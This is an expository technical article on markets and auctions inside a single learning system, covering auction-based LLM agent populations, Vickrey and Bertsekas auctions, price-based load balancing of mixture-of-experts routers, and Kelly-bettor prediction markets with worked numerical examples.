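# Prediction markets and auctions among the components of one learning system

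## Components, internal money and the two problems markets are asked to solve

A market-based learning system is a single machine-learning system whose parts trade with one another. Each part, or component, forecasts, bids or acts on its own and holds a balance of internal money, a number that falls when the component pays and rises when another pays it. The designer sets the rules of trade. Prices and balances then determine, in place of a central controller, how much weight a forecast carries, which component acts next, or which one gets a share of limited memory or computation. Researchers have built such systems since the 1980s and have called the components subagents, primitives, traders, classifiers or hypotheses.

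*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example in which all the components run on one frozen language model. They differ only in their prompts, bids and wealth (the internal money they hold). Each component uses one prompt to decide from the current observation whether it is eligible to act, and another to produce the action. For mathematics problems, the starting population consists of planners, executors and verifiers, each restricted to short outputs. They all receive the same record of the work so far, and the environment gives a single reward for the final outcome.

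At each step the eligible component with the highest bid wins control, acts, and pays its bid to the component that acted just before it. The first winner has no predecessor, so it pays "the house", and that money leaves the system. The last component to act collects the reward. Suppose a planner bids 2, an executor 5 and a verifier 6, each eligible only at its own stage, and a correct answer brings a reward of 10. The planner gains 3 (it pays 2 and receives 5), the executor gains 1 (it pays 5 and receives 6), and the verifier gains 4 (it pays 6 and collects 10). The planner profits without collecting the reward because it left the problem in a state the executor would pay for. If the answers keep coming out wrong, the verifier loses 6 each time and goes bankrupt. The executor is then no longer paid and starts to lose money too. The payments thus perform credit assignment, the task of deciding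 how much each component contributed to a result, without any component inspecting the whole sequence.

Between tasks, the system charges the components rent and deletes those that have run out of money. It fills the vacancies with altered copies of the richest components and amended versions of failed ones. The first time a newcomer can bid, the system sets its bid just above the highest competing bid, which guarantees it one trial. The newcomer's bid never changes afterwards.

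On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the population built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 15.9% before training. After training, its best run scored 57.0% and its mean over runs was 43.9%, while a single agent on the same model with no restriction on its outputs scored 51.9%. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an account for Harvard's Kempner Institute of these populations of 10 to 17 agents, compares the best run with the single agent and omits the mean. On a financial research benchmark, the population's mean was higher than the single agent's score, 52.5% to 45.0%. Qi and colleagues found that the mean on that benchmark fell to 48.0% without the auction and to 26.0% without the amended versions of failed components, so the turnover of the population mattered more there than the bidding.

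### Pooling information and assigning control

Designers use markets for two different jobs inside a learning system. One is to combine information. Suppose three components put the chance of rain at 90, 60 and 20 per cent, and the system needs one figure. All three can contribute to it, and once the day is over the system can score every forecast, including any that it ignored.

The other problem is assigning control or capacity. Economy of Minds deals almost entirely with this problem. A robot arm cannot move left and right at once, and memory given to one component is unavailable to the rest, so most components must go without. The system observes the result of the action it chose, but not what the other actions would have led to. The difference in feedback between the two problems is one reason to use a different mechanism for each.

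The idea that a mind is made of many small parts is older than the idea of paying those parts. In Pandemonium, Oliver Selfridge's pattern-recognition scheme of the late 1950s, "demons" shouted louder the better an image matched their feature, and a decision demon picked the loudest. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind*, from the 1980s, described thought as the joint product of many simple agents. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) lists work by both men among the antecedents of its auction-based design.

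### What internal money does

Payments between components probably began with John Holland's classifier systems, according to *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* by Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber. Holland's classifiers are condition-action rules that bid to post messages and pay the rules that set up their conditions. In his scheme, money could appear out of nothing, which may cause inflation. Later designs therefore imposed money conservation, which means that one component receives whatever another pays, and new money enters only as reward. The three-step example above nearly meets this condition. A reward of 10 came in, 2 went to the house, and the components together gained the other 8. Without conservation, a component can grow rich on payments that no reward backed, so its wealth no longer indicates that it did anything useful.

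Designs differ in how they use wealth. Holland's rules bid more as they accumulate strength, their form of wealth. In the basic algorithm of *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025), wealth only caps the bid, so a component that offers 8 but holds 5 bids 5. In Economy of Minds, wealth determines only which components survive and whose prompts the system copies, not how much a component bids.

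A component's wealth can differ greatly from the price it bids. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt one version of Eric Baum's Hayek machine, an auction-based learner, and ran it on a small maze with a reward of 100. All the surviving components came to bid 100, which was what control was worth, but their wealth in one recorded solution ranged from about 104 to 951 because it still reflected how much profit each had made along the way.

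### Why pay locally at all

The usual argument for prices over a controller comes from Hayek, the economist after whom Baum named his machine. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) held that the facts needed to run an economy never exist in one place. They are scattered among people who know about, for example, an idle machine or a half-empty ship, and much of this knowledge cannot be put into statistics and sent to a planning board. If a source of tin fails, or somebody finds a new use for it, users need only learn that tin has become more expensive in order to economise, and hardly any of them need to know why. The adjustment then spreads to substitutes for tin, and to substitutes for those substitutes, without anyone surveying the whole economy.

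Hayek's argument loses some of its force inside a computer, because a designer can read the memory of every component, while a ministry cannot get at everything a shipper knows. A less familiar passage in the same essay carries over better. Hayek argues there that even one mind with all the data would not recompute every relation between ends and means at each small change. It would attach a numerical index to each scarce resource and work with the indices. On this view, prices save computation even where no information is hidden. Qi and colleagues make the related engineering point that if every decision passes through one orchestrating program, that program is a bottleneck and a single point of failure, and its work grows with the number of agents it manages.

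But markets have a strong rival in backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks. It computes how a small change to each parameter would alter the error, and this gradient gives the search a direction. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, who favour markets, concede that blindly trying out large numbers of simple agents is inefficient by comparison. Local payments look most attractive where no such gradient is available, as when improving prompts for a frozen model.

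### States, rewards and action values

To say whether an auction has picked the right component, one needs a measure of what acting is worth. Reinforcement learning, the study of learning from reward, supplies it. A state describes the situation at a given moment; an action moves the system to another state; a reward is a number the environment returns. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later, so that a reward one step away counts γ times its face value. The action value of an action *a* in a state *s*, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), is the total discounted reward to be expected from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards:

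*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of [ *r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) ],

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available there.

Suppose a task has two steps and γ = 0.9. In the starting state, "grab" gives a reward of 3 and ends the task, while "prepare" gives no reward and leads to a second state. There, "finish" gives 10 and "quit" gives 1, and both end the task. Working backwards, we get *Q* values of 10 for finish and 1 for quit, then 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for prepare and 3 for grab. Prepare is therefore the better first action, even though it gives no immediate reward. With γ = 0.2, prepare would be worth only 2, and grab would be better.

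Each action can instead belong to its own component. If every component bids the action value of its action, the highest bid always selects an optimal action, and nobody has to compute the maximum centrally. Chang and colleagues prove this and credit Baum with the informal observation. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* had proposed a price mechanism in which the market price comes to estimate the future reward from using a given agent. Chang and colleagues also show how the 9 can reach the component that prepares. That component's revenue is its own reward plus the discounted winning bid at the next step, which has the same form as the equation above. Whether bids settle at the action values depends heavily on who pays and how much.

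### One auction under two rules

Three components, A, B and C, bid for a single turn that is worth 5 to A, 3 to B and 2 to C. The highest bidder wins, and pays its own bid in a first-price auction or the second-highest bid in a second-price auction. The second-price auction is also called a Vickrey auction because Vickrey (1961) proposed it in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*. If B and C bid their true values, A's gain depends on its own bid as follows.

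| A's bid | A's gain, first-price | A's gain, second-price |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 0 (B wins) | 0 (B wins) |
| 3.01 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 (truthful) | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | −1 | 2 |

Under the first-price rule, A gains nothing from a truthful bid, even if it wins. A does best by bidding slightly more than 3, but to find that figure it has to predict B's bid. If A predicts that B will bid 2 and so bids 2.50, it loses the turn to B's bid of 3, even though the turn was worth more to A than to anyone else.

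Under the second-price rule, A's bid decides whether A wins but not what it pays. The winner pays the highest rival bid, so a component that bids truthfully wins when the turn is worth more to it than that price and avoids winning at a loss. B, for instance, could beat A by bidding 6, but it would then pay 5 for a turn worth 3 to it. No bid can do better than a truthful one, whatever the component's rivals bid, so economists call truthful bidding a dominant strategy. They call a rule incentive-compatible when each participant does best by reporting truthfully.

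The proof assumes that each component knows what the turn is worth to it, and that this value does not depend on anybody's bids. The second assumption fails in a chain of auctions, because part of the value of acting now is what the next winner will pay.

### Equilibrium, contracts and regret

For linked auctions, Chang and colleagues can give only a weaker guarantee. They show that bidding one's action value is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant gains by deviating alone. An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be a bad outcome. In their example of a second-price auction, a turn is worth 1 to one component and 2 to another. If the component with the lower value bids 100 and its rival bids 0, the high bidder wins, pays 0 and gains 1. The rival could win only by bidding over 100, and would then pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither gains by changing its bid alone, so the turn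 stays with the component to which it is worth less.

The basic instrument for pooling information is a contract that pays 1 if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise. The contract is worth 0.8 on average to a trader who puts the probability at 0.8, so at a price of 0.6 that trader expects to gain 0.2 by buying. A trader who puts the probability at 0.3 expects to gain 0.3 by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so the price can be read as a forecast. A market in such contracts is called a prediction market. A designer can also pay for forecasts directly through a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the highest expected payment when they report the probability they believe.

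A learner's regret is the total reward of the best fixed alternative in hindsight, minus the learner's own total. If always following one component would have earned 70 over a hundred rounds, always following another would have earned 55, and the system earned 64, its regret is 6. If regret per round shrinks towards zero, the system does as well in the long run as the best single component, although it started without information about which one that was.

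Qi and colleagues use a more demanding benchmark, an oracle that picks the best eligible component at every step. If every bid is within β of the true action value, the winner's action value is at most 2β below that of the oracle's choice, because the winner bids at least as much and each of the two bids can be off by at most β. Summing this shortfall over the discounted steps of an episode bounds the regret, and if β shrinks from one episode to the next, average regret vanishes. The theorem assumes that β shrinks, and another result in the paper shows only that, under favourable conditions, the highest surviving bid comes within a fixed margin of the best component's expected takings. That margin is the largest premium that newcomers add to their bids, and it does not go to zero, so the paper does not establish vanishing regret for the system as built.

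### Fixed programs and learning components

Talk of incentives fits some designs much better than others. The components in Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's framework are programs that don't maximise anything, and those in Economy of Minds keep the same prompt and bid for life, so neither kind can respond to an incentive. A component that bids more than it earns goes bankrupt, while one that bids less makes a profit until a newcomer bids slightly more and takes its turns. Any truthfulness in the bids is therefore a property of the surviving population, and it depends on a supply of good newcomers and enough trials to tell them from bad ones.

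In Chang and colleagues' system, by contrast, each component sets its bids with its own neural network, which reinforcement learning trains to raise that component's payoff. A component can therefore learn to shade its bids or exploit a rival's habits, so the pricing rule matters directly and Nash equilibrium becomes the natural tool of analysis. In one intermediate case, Kwee and colleagues kept fixed rules for action but adjusted the bids by temporal-difference learning, a standard method for updating value estimates, to speed up convergence.

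Markets between agents with separate owners differ from markets inside one learning system, even when the agents are AI systems. The agents' money buys things outside the market, and their owners have purposes that no designer chose. Inside one learning system, the designer may copy a component, delete it or reverse its trades. For example, when a component goes bankrupt during a task in the training loop of Economy of Minds, the program removes it, restores the survivors' balances and runs the task again.

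## Prices that ration shared capacity

In the simplest of these designs, the system posts a price for a shared resource, such as memory or processor time, instead of holding an auction. Each component can take any amount at that price. The system then raises or lowers the price until total demand fits the capacity.

### The price as a Lagrange multiplier

Suppose component *i* gets a benefit *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) from an amount *x*ᵢ of the resource, and the capacity is *C*. The designer wants to maximise Σ *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) subject to Σ *x*ᵢ ≤ *C*. Lagrange's method replaces the constraint with a charge *p* per unit, the multiplier:

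*L*(*x*, *p*) = Σ *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *p* (Σ *x*ᵢ − *C*) = Σ [ *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *p* *x*ᵢ ] + *pC*.

For a fixed *p*, the right-hand side splits into a separate problem for each component. Each component maximises its own benefit minus *p* times its use, so it takes units until the next one is worth only *p*, when *u*ᵢ′(*x*ᵢ) = *p*. If the benefits are concave (each extra unit is worth no more than the one before), some price makes these separate choices produce the best overall allocation. The multiplier *p* also measures the value of a little more capacity.

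To find the price, the system needs to know only total demand. It repeats the update

*p* ← max(0, *p* + η (Σ *x*ᵢ(*p*) − *C*)),

where *x*ᵢ(*p*) is what component *i* takes at price *p* and η is a small step size. The price rises when demand exceeds capacity and falls when capacity is left over.

Two components have benefits 2 ln *x*₁ and ln *x*₂ and share a capacity of 6. At a price of *p*, they demand 2/*p* and 1/*p*, so total demand is 3/*p*, which equals 6 when the price is 0.5. The first component then gets 4 units and the second gets 2. Starting from a price of 1 with η = 0.05, the update runs as follows.

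| Price | First component takes | Second component takes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.850 | 2.35 | 1.18 | 3.53 |
| 0.726 | 2.75 | 1.38 | 4.13 |
| 0.633 | 3.16 | 1.58 | 4.74 |
| 0.570 | 3.51 | 1.75 | 5.26 |

After eight updates the price is 0.502.

All this assumes that components take the price as given, but a large component could do better by understating its needs. If the first component behaved as though its benefit were only ln *x*₁, the price would settle at 1/3 and the component would get 3 units for a payment of 1. Its true benefit minus its payment would be 2 ln 3 − 1, or about 1.20, compared with 0.77 if it responded honestly. The total benefit to both components would fall from 3.47 to 3.30.

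### When the price settles and when it cycles

Near the solution of this example, each update multiplies the price error by about 1 − 12η, where η is the step size. A step of 0.05 therefore removes about 60% of the error each time, but any step above 1/6 makes the price overshoot by a growing amount. At η = 0.2, the price ends up alternating between roughly 0.36, where total demand is 8.4, and 0.85, where it is 3.6.

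A suitable step size fixes this when benefits are concave. If the components respond optimally, the Lagrangian becomes a convex function of the price, with slope *C* minus total demand, so each update moves the price in the downhill direction. If a price change of δ never changes demand by more than *M*δ, the price converges for any fixed step size below 2/*M*. Logarithmic benefits meet this condition only if a floor keeps the price away from zero. If demand jumps but stays bounded, the price still converges when the step size shrinks towards zero slowly enough, such as 1/*n* at the *n*th update.

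Without concavity, there may be no price that produces the best allocation. Suppose that each of two components gains 3 from 4 units and nothing from fewer, and capacity is again 6. Below a price of 0.75 per unit they demand 8 units in total, and above it they demand none. The best allocation gives 4 units to one of them, but because the two are identical, a price can produce this only at exactly 0.75, with an arbitrary tie-break.

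When several resources each have their own price, the downhill argument still holds as long as each payment is subtracted from the component's benefit. It can fail when components pay out of what they earn by selling their own goods, because a price change then also changes their budgets. The economist Herbert Scarf gave the standard example in 1960. Three traders each own one unit of a different good. Each wants two goods in equal amounts: the first wants goods 1 and 2, the second wants goods 2 and 3, and the third wants goods 3 and 1. All three prices are equal in equilibrium.

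Suppose the prices are 1, 1 and 2. The first trader can buy half a unit of each good it wants, the second a third of a unit and the third two thirds. Demand is then 7/6 for good 1, 5/6 for good 2 and 1 for good 3. The update raises the first price and lowers the second but leaves the third unchanged, although the third is the one that is too high relative to the other two. If prices move continuously at a rate equal to excess demand, their product and the sum of their squares both stay constant, so the prices circle the equilibrium forever.

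Prices converge if the goods are gross substitutes, which means that raising the price of one good never reduces demand for another. Scarf's traders violate this condition because they want their goods only in pairs, and components that are valuable only together would violate it too. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh rely on such a convergence result when they propose a "wide market", where the system's state is divided into many goods and components trade quantities of each. They aim for a Walrasian equilibrium, in which the components buy the full supply, none pays more than its bundle is worth to it, and each gets the bundle it prefers at the current prices. They warn that finding such an equilibrium is often intractable, and they assume a routine that finds it. Once output prices are known, the chain rule gives the input prices, much as backpropagation passes errors backwards.

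### Bertsekas's auction for whole items

Many resources come in whole units. Suppose *n* components need one item each from a set of *n*, and the designer wants the assignment with the highest total value. Dimitri Bertsekas's auction algorithm starts with all prices at zero and repeats three steps until every component holds an item:

1. Pick a component without an item, and subtract the current price of each item from that item's value to the component.
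2. Find the item with the highest net value, and raise its price by the gap between the highest and second-highest net values, plus a small amount ε.
3. Give the component that item, and take it from any previous holder.

Suppose component A values two items at 10 and 6, B values them at 9 and 2, and ε is 0.4. A bids first. It values item 1 at 4 more than item 2, so it adds ε to that difference and takes item 1 at a price of 4.4. For B, item 1 is now worth 4.6 after subtracting its price, which is 2.6 more than item 2. B therefore takes item 1 from A and raises the price by 2.6 plus ε, to 7.4. A would now gain only 2.6 from item 1, so it takes item 2. The total value is 15, while the opposite assignment would have given 12.

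Without ε, the auction could go on forever. If three components valued the same two items equally and had no use for the third, the gap between each component's best and second-best options would be zero, and they could keep taking the items from one another at unchanged prices. With ε, every bid raises a price by at least ε, until the third item is the best choice for one of them.

When the auction ends, each component's item is within ε of its best choice at the final prices, so the total value minus prices can be at most *n*ε higher in any other assignment. Both assignments use every item once, so the prices cancel, and the total value found is within *n*ε of the maximum. If all values are whole numbers and ε is below 1/*n*, the result is optimal, as in the example, where *n*ε was 0.8. A smaller ε can require many more rounds.

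### Sending tokens to experts

Large language models contain a rationing problem of this kind. A mixture-of-experts network replaces one large block with many subnetworks, called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a router scores all the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026) reports that most of the leading open language models of 2026 use this design. Without correction, the router tends to favour a few experts, which then train on more tokens and are sent still more, while the processors that hold the other experts sit idle.

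*A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2025) treats routing as an assignment problem. The goal is to choose *K* of *E* experts for each of *T* tokens, maximising the sum of the router's scores while giving every expert exactly *L* = *KT*/*E* tokens. Each choice is all or nothing, but allowing fractional assignments would not raise the best total. Prices can therefore support the best assignment, unlike in the example with two all-or-nothing components.

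BASE layers, which Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2021, balance the load across experts by running a truncated version of Bertsekas's auction on every training batch. Han and Zhong object to the computation this requires, since a large model would have to run the auction in every mixture-of-experts layer for every batch. The more common method at the time was a balance loss, which adds a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but its gradients interfere with those that improve predictions.

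In 2024 DeepSeek's researchers proposed a method that requires less computation, and the company used it to train DeepSeek-V3. Each expert has a bias, initially zero, that the router adds to the expert's score when it selects experts. After each batch, the bias falls by a fixed amount, usually 0.001, if the expert was overloaded and rises by the same amount if it was underloaded. The bias affects which experts process a token but not how the network weights their outputs.

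Suppose two experts share four tokens, each token goes to one expert, and the first expert's scores exceed the second's by 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 and −0.10. Without biases, the first expert gets three tokens and the second gets one. With *u* = 0.01, the gap between the biases grows by 0.02 per batch. If the scores stay the same, the gap reaches 0.06 after three batches and the third token moves to the second expert, so each has two. This lowers the sum of scores by 0.05, the smallest reduction that balances the loads.

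### The bias as a price

Han and Zhong derive this rule from the Lagrangian of the assignment problem. The corresponding price update would change each bias in proportion to *L* minus the expert's load, whereas DeepSeek's version changes it in the same direction by a fixed amount. A bias is therefore a price with its sign reversed. In *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that optimal biases exist for a single batch, and that under them the best balanced assignment gives every token a set of its highest-scoring experts, up to ties.

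The update may not find such biases. Han and Zhong show that if the scores never change and *u* is small enough, every load eventually comes within *E* − 1 tokens of its target and stays there. In their experiments, with 64 experts and about 262,000 tokens per batch, that would be a deviation of about 0.3%. But the theorem requires *u* to be less than half the smallest difference between any two tokens' score gaps. With so many gaps between −1 and 1, at least two must differ by less than 0.00001, so the usual *u* of 0.001 is over 200 times too large for the theorem to apply to these models.

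In their second result, the scores vary and are drawn independently from fixed distributions. With steps that shrink as 1/*n*, the expected regret against the best fixed biases grows only logarithmically with the number of updates. Hernanz points out that the scores don't respond to the bias in either result. They can during training, because the bias affects which tokens an expert learns from.

Other work has changed the update or the model of the market:

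- *Binary-Integer-Programming Based Algorithm for Expert Load Balancing in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2025) computes the biases from the dual of the assignment problem at each routing gate, instead of waiting for the end of the batch.
- In *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), an over-used expert's price rises and increases a penalty in the training loss. The price depends on a moving average of past routing, which damps the noise of single batches.
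- *Three Phases of Expert Routing* (2026) models the tokens as players in a congestion game, where an expert becomes less attractive as its load grows. If that effect is linear and the model includes a term favouring spread-out choices, there is exactly one equilibrium, and every expert receives some load in it.

Quantile balancing removes the step size. For each token, it finds the score an expert must beat to be selected, and from that score, the smallest bias that would get a given expert selected. It then sets that expert's bias so that a fraction *K*/*E* of the tokens would select it. In market terms, the system computes the demand curve from one batch and sets the next batch's price where demand meets capacity. The price is only approximate because the cutoffs are computed with the old biases and the next batch contains different tokens.

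### What happens to the loads

Han and Zhong trained models with 1 billion parameters and kept the best of 54 settings for each rule. DeepSeek's rule reached a validation loss of 3.654 with an average load imbalance of 0.089. A balance loss gave more even loads (0.074) but worse predictions (3.690). The rule with steps shrinking as 1/√*n* had the lowest loss, 3.646, and the worst balance by a very small margin. With only one selected run per rule, such a small difference is weak evidence.

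The fixed step can also be too slow. Hernanz measured this in models with 55 and 108 million active parameters (those that one token uses), trained with either AdamW or Muon, two rules for turning gradients into weight changes. When Muon trained all the smaller model's weight matrices except its input and output tables, the router of the first mixture-of-experts layer began to score the same experts highest for almost every token. The scores of different experts drifted as much as 0.6 to 1.0 apart, but two biases can separate by only 0.002 per step, so the biases took hundreds of steps to catch up. Soon after the learning rate peaked, the busiest expert averaged about four times its fair share, compared with 1.1 times under AdamW. When only the router was switched from Muon to AdamW, the figure was 6.6 times.

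Quadrupling the bias step removed most of this overload, but larger steps can cause oscillation, as in the two-component example. The developers of one large model, Trinity Large, damped the update because they suspected that it oscillated near balance. Kimi K3's developers reported that a fixed step either adapts slowly or oscillates, and used quantiles instead. The overload did no clear harm in Hernanz's small models, but these had no limit on an expert's load. With experts on separate devices, it would slow training. Large models can also be overloaded. Hernanz cites NVIDIA's report on Nemotron 3 Ultra, which used both biases and a balance loss. After 12 trillion tokens, the busiest expert in its first mixture-of-experts layer received about 12 times its fair share, although the figure for the median layer stayed near 1.2.

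One price per expert also cannot balance every part of a batch. Neitemeier and colleagues trained models with 7.5 billion parameters and 256 experts. In the worst-balanced layer under quantile balancing, the busiest expert received 1.74 times its fair share over a whole training step, but 6.38 times within the small groups of tokens that the devices process together. The price responds only to the total, where imbalances in different groups partly cancel. Correcting the router's gradients within each group reduced the within-group figure to 4.49. Each method was run only once.

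In *PMR*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) call their version "congestion prices". Their router matches a token to shared prototypes, which are learned patterns that each have their own scores for the experts, and then subtracts each expert's price from those scores. When they set the prices to zero in two fully trained models, the loads became less even in every layer, so the routers had not learned to balance the load without the prices. The test used only two short text sequences and did not compare prices with other balancing methods. In a separate comparison on one small model, replacing a balance loss with prices raised mean accuracy on seven benchmarks from 38.8% to 39.4%.

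Prices can also apply to hardware. *RankCast* (2026) describes a scheme for running trained models. The experts on each device share a price. While the model processes a prompt, the system updates these prices every eight passes, raising them for devices that stay overloaded. It limits the size of each change and the total adjustment.

### Prices without wealth

The bias acts as a price when the router ranks experts and then drops out of the calculation, so no payment passes from tokens to experts. An expert in heavy demand therefore accumulates no wealth, and its past success does not give it more influence or lead the system to copy it. Its high price leads the router to send some tokens to other experts, but the mechanism does not add a second expert of the same kind, whereas a high price in a market might attract competitors.

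The experts also have no interests of their own, since gradients from the whole network's loss train both them and the router. The router computes the scores, so the experts do not report what a token is worth to them and cannot understate their needs to lower the price, as the earlier component did. But the scores are not independent valuations, so the best balanced assignment is best only by the router's estimates. The designer also chose to give every expert an equal quota, and the price enforces that quota even if some experts would be more useful with a larger share.

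The mathematics is easier without wealth. In Scarf's economy, prices cycle because they determine what traders can afford. Tokens have no budgets, so the assignment problem keeps its convex dual function, and with fixed scores a suitable update moves prices towards that function's minimum. If experts earned the prices and spent the proceeds on capacity, this argument would no longer guarantee convergence.

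## Betting markets that weight forecasts by wealth

In a betting market for forecasts, components bet against one another on an outcome. Money moves to those that assigned more probability to what happened, and each component's wealth sets its weight in the next forecast.

### One round of betting

Component *i* holds a share *w*ᵢ of the total wealth and assigns probability *p*ᵢ to an event. The shares sum to 1. A "yes" contract costs *p* and pays 1 if the event occurs, and a "no" contract costs 1 − *p* and pays 1 if it does not.

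A component that stakes everything on the contract it considers underpriced maximises its expected profit, but its first mistake ruins it. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, maximises the expected logarithm of wealth instead, and with it the long-run rate of growth. If a component spends a fraction *a* of its wealth on yes contracts and the rest on no contracts, it ends up with *w*ᵢ*a*/*p* if the event occurs and *w*ᵢ(1 − *a*)/(1 − *p*) otherwise. By its own forecast, the expected logarithm of its wealth is

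*p*ᵢ ln *a* + (1 − *p*ᵢ) ln(1 − *a*) + terms that do not contain *a*,

which is highest at *a* = *p*ᵢ. A Kelly bettor therefore divides its wealth between the two contracts in proportion to its forecast, whatever the price. One contract of each kind costs 1 and returns 1 for certain, so such pairs cancel, and only the excess of one kind is a real bet.

The price has to make the payout equal the money staked, whatever happens. The components spend Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ on yes contracts, which buys Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ/*p* of them. If the event occurs, these contracts must pay out the total wealth of 1, so

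*p* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ.

The no contracts lead to the same equation. The price is thus the mean of the forecasts, weighted by wealth. Once the outcome *y* is known, each component's wealth changes to

*w*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ(*y*)/*p*(*y*),

where *p*ᵢ(*y*) is the probability that the component gave to what happened and *p*(*y*) is the market's. If A and B start with equal wealth and forecast 0.8 and 0.4, the price is 0.6.

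| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth before | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Forecast | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Spent on yes at 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Spent on no at 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Wealth if the event occurs | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Wealth if it does not | 1/4 | 3/4 |

After each bettor's opposing bets cancel, A has bet half its wealth on the event and B has bet a third of its wealth against it. If the event occurs and both repeat their forecasts, the next price is 0.67.

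### Wealth as a Bayesian weight

The wealth update is Bayes' rule. If *w*ᵢ is the prior probability that component *i* is the correct model of the world, and *p*ᵢ(*y*) is the probability the component gave the outcome, then its posterior probability is *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ(*y*) divided by the sum of the same product over all components. That sum is the market's price for the outcome, so the posterior equals the component's new wealth.

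Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth and fixed forecasts drawn at random between 0 and 1. Because the forecasts were fixed, the market could learn only through transfers of wealth between bettors. The event had a true probability of 0.5, and over 150 rounds the price closely followed the observed frequency. In one run the event occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and the distribution of wealth over forecasts then matched the Bayesian posterior from a uniform prior.

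The analysis assumes that bettors follow the Kelly rule and ignore their own effect on the price. This is a strong assumption about people, but a designer can program components to behave this way.

### The guarantee on log loss

Log loss measures a forecast by −ln *p*(*y*), which is small when the forecast gave the actual outcome a high probability. Let *L* be the market's total log loss over a series of rounds and *L*ᵢ that of component *i*. Multiplying the wealth updates together gives the component's final wealth:

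*w*ᵢ × Π *p*ᵢ(*y*)/*p*(*y*) = *w*ᵢ *e*^(*L* − *L*ᵢ).

No component can own more than all the money, so this is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives

*L* ≤ *L*ᵢ + ln(1/*w*ᵢ),

where *w*ᵢ is the component's initial share. With 100 components that start equal, the market's total loss exceeds that of the best one by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, however many rounds they play. Over 1,000 rounds that is less than 0.005 per round. The proof uses only the conservation of money, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes, and the components may change their forecasts from round to round.

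A component that gives probability zero to something that then happens loses all its wealth and can never bet again. One that forecasts badly for a long time and then becomes accurate needs many rounds to regain influence.

### When every component is wrong

The guarantee compares the market with the best single component, but a mixture of components may be much better than any of them. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues examine two Kelly bettors, one who always forecasts 0.3 and one who always forecasts 0.8, when the true probability is 0.6. If the first held 40% of the wealth and the second 60%, the price would equal the true probability. But the second almost surely ends up with all the money, so the price settles at 0.8.

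Their proof compares the wealth of the two bettors. The price cancels out of the ratio, which changes each round only by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the outcome. By the law of large numbers, the average change in its logarithm approaches the difference between their expected log scores, where a forecast *q* has the expected score

0.6 ln *q* + 0.4 ln(1 − *q*).

This is −0.865 for 0.3 and −0.778 for 0.8, so the logarithm of the ratio rises by 0.087 per round on average, and the ratio eventually exceeds any limit. Chance can hide the trend for some time. After 100 rounds, the bettor with the worse forecast is still richer in almost a quarter of cases.

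The component with the best expected log score wins, even if another component's forecast is closer to the true probability. Between forecasts of 0.3 and 0.8, for example, 0.8 wins only when the true probability is above about 0.561, although it is the closer forecast for any true probability above 0.55.

Bayes' rule has the same weakness when no hypothesis is correct, because it converges on the one hypothesis that fits best. The price of 0.8 loses 0.105 more per round than a forecast of 0.6 would, and more data will not reduce that difference.

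Economists call this process market selection and study whether traders with inaccurate beliefs eventually lose their money. As Kets and colleagues recount, Blume and Easley obtained a similar result in 1992 for traders who invest a fixed fraction of their wealth, in a setting where total wealth can change. Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, considered traders who plan their consumption and investment optimally over an infinite future. If these traders are equally patient and can bet on every possible outcome, only those with the most accurate beliefs survive. In a different model, De Long and colleagues found in 1990 that traders with wrong beliefs can survive because they take more risk and so earn higher returns.

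*On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets* (2024) shows that the market's forecast becomes right if some participant has a strategy that survives against any combination of rivals, from any initial distribution of wealth. Neither bettor in the example has such a strategy, since a rival that forecast 0.6 would take both bettors' money.

### Smaller bets

One remedy is for every component to stake only a fraction λ of the Kelly amount, as many gamblers do to limit their risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to full Kelly betting on a revised forecast, λ*p*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*p*, which blends the component's own forecast with the price. If all components use the same λ, the price is still the wealth-weighted mean, but each bet transfers less wealth. In the example with A and B, λ = 0.2 turns A's forecast of 0.8 into 0.64, and when the event occurs, A's wealth rises from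 0.5 to 0.53 instead of 0.67. If the fractions differ, each forecast's weight in the price is proportional to λᵢ*w*ᵢ, so a component can signal low confidence by betting less.

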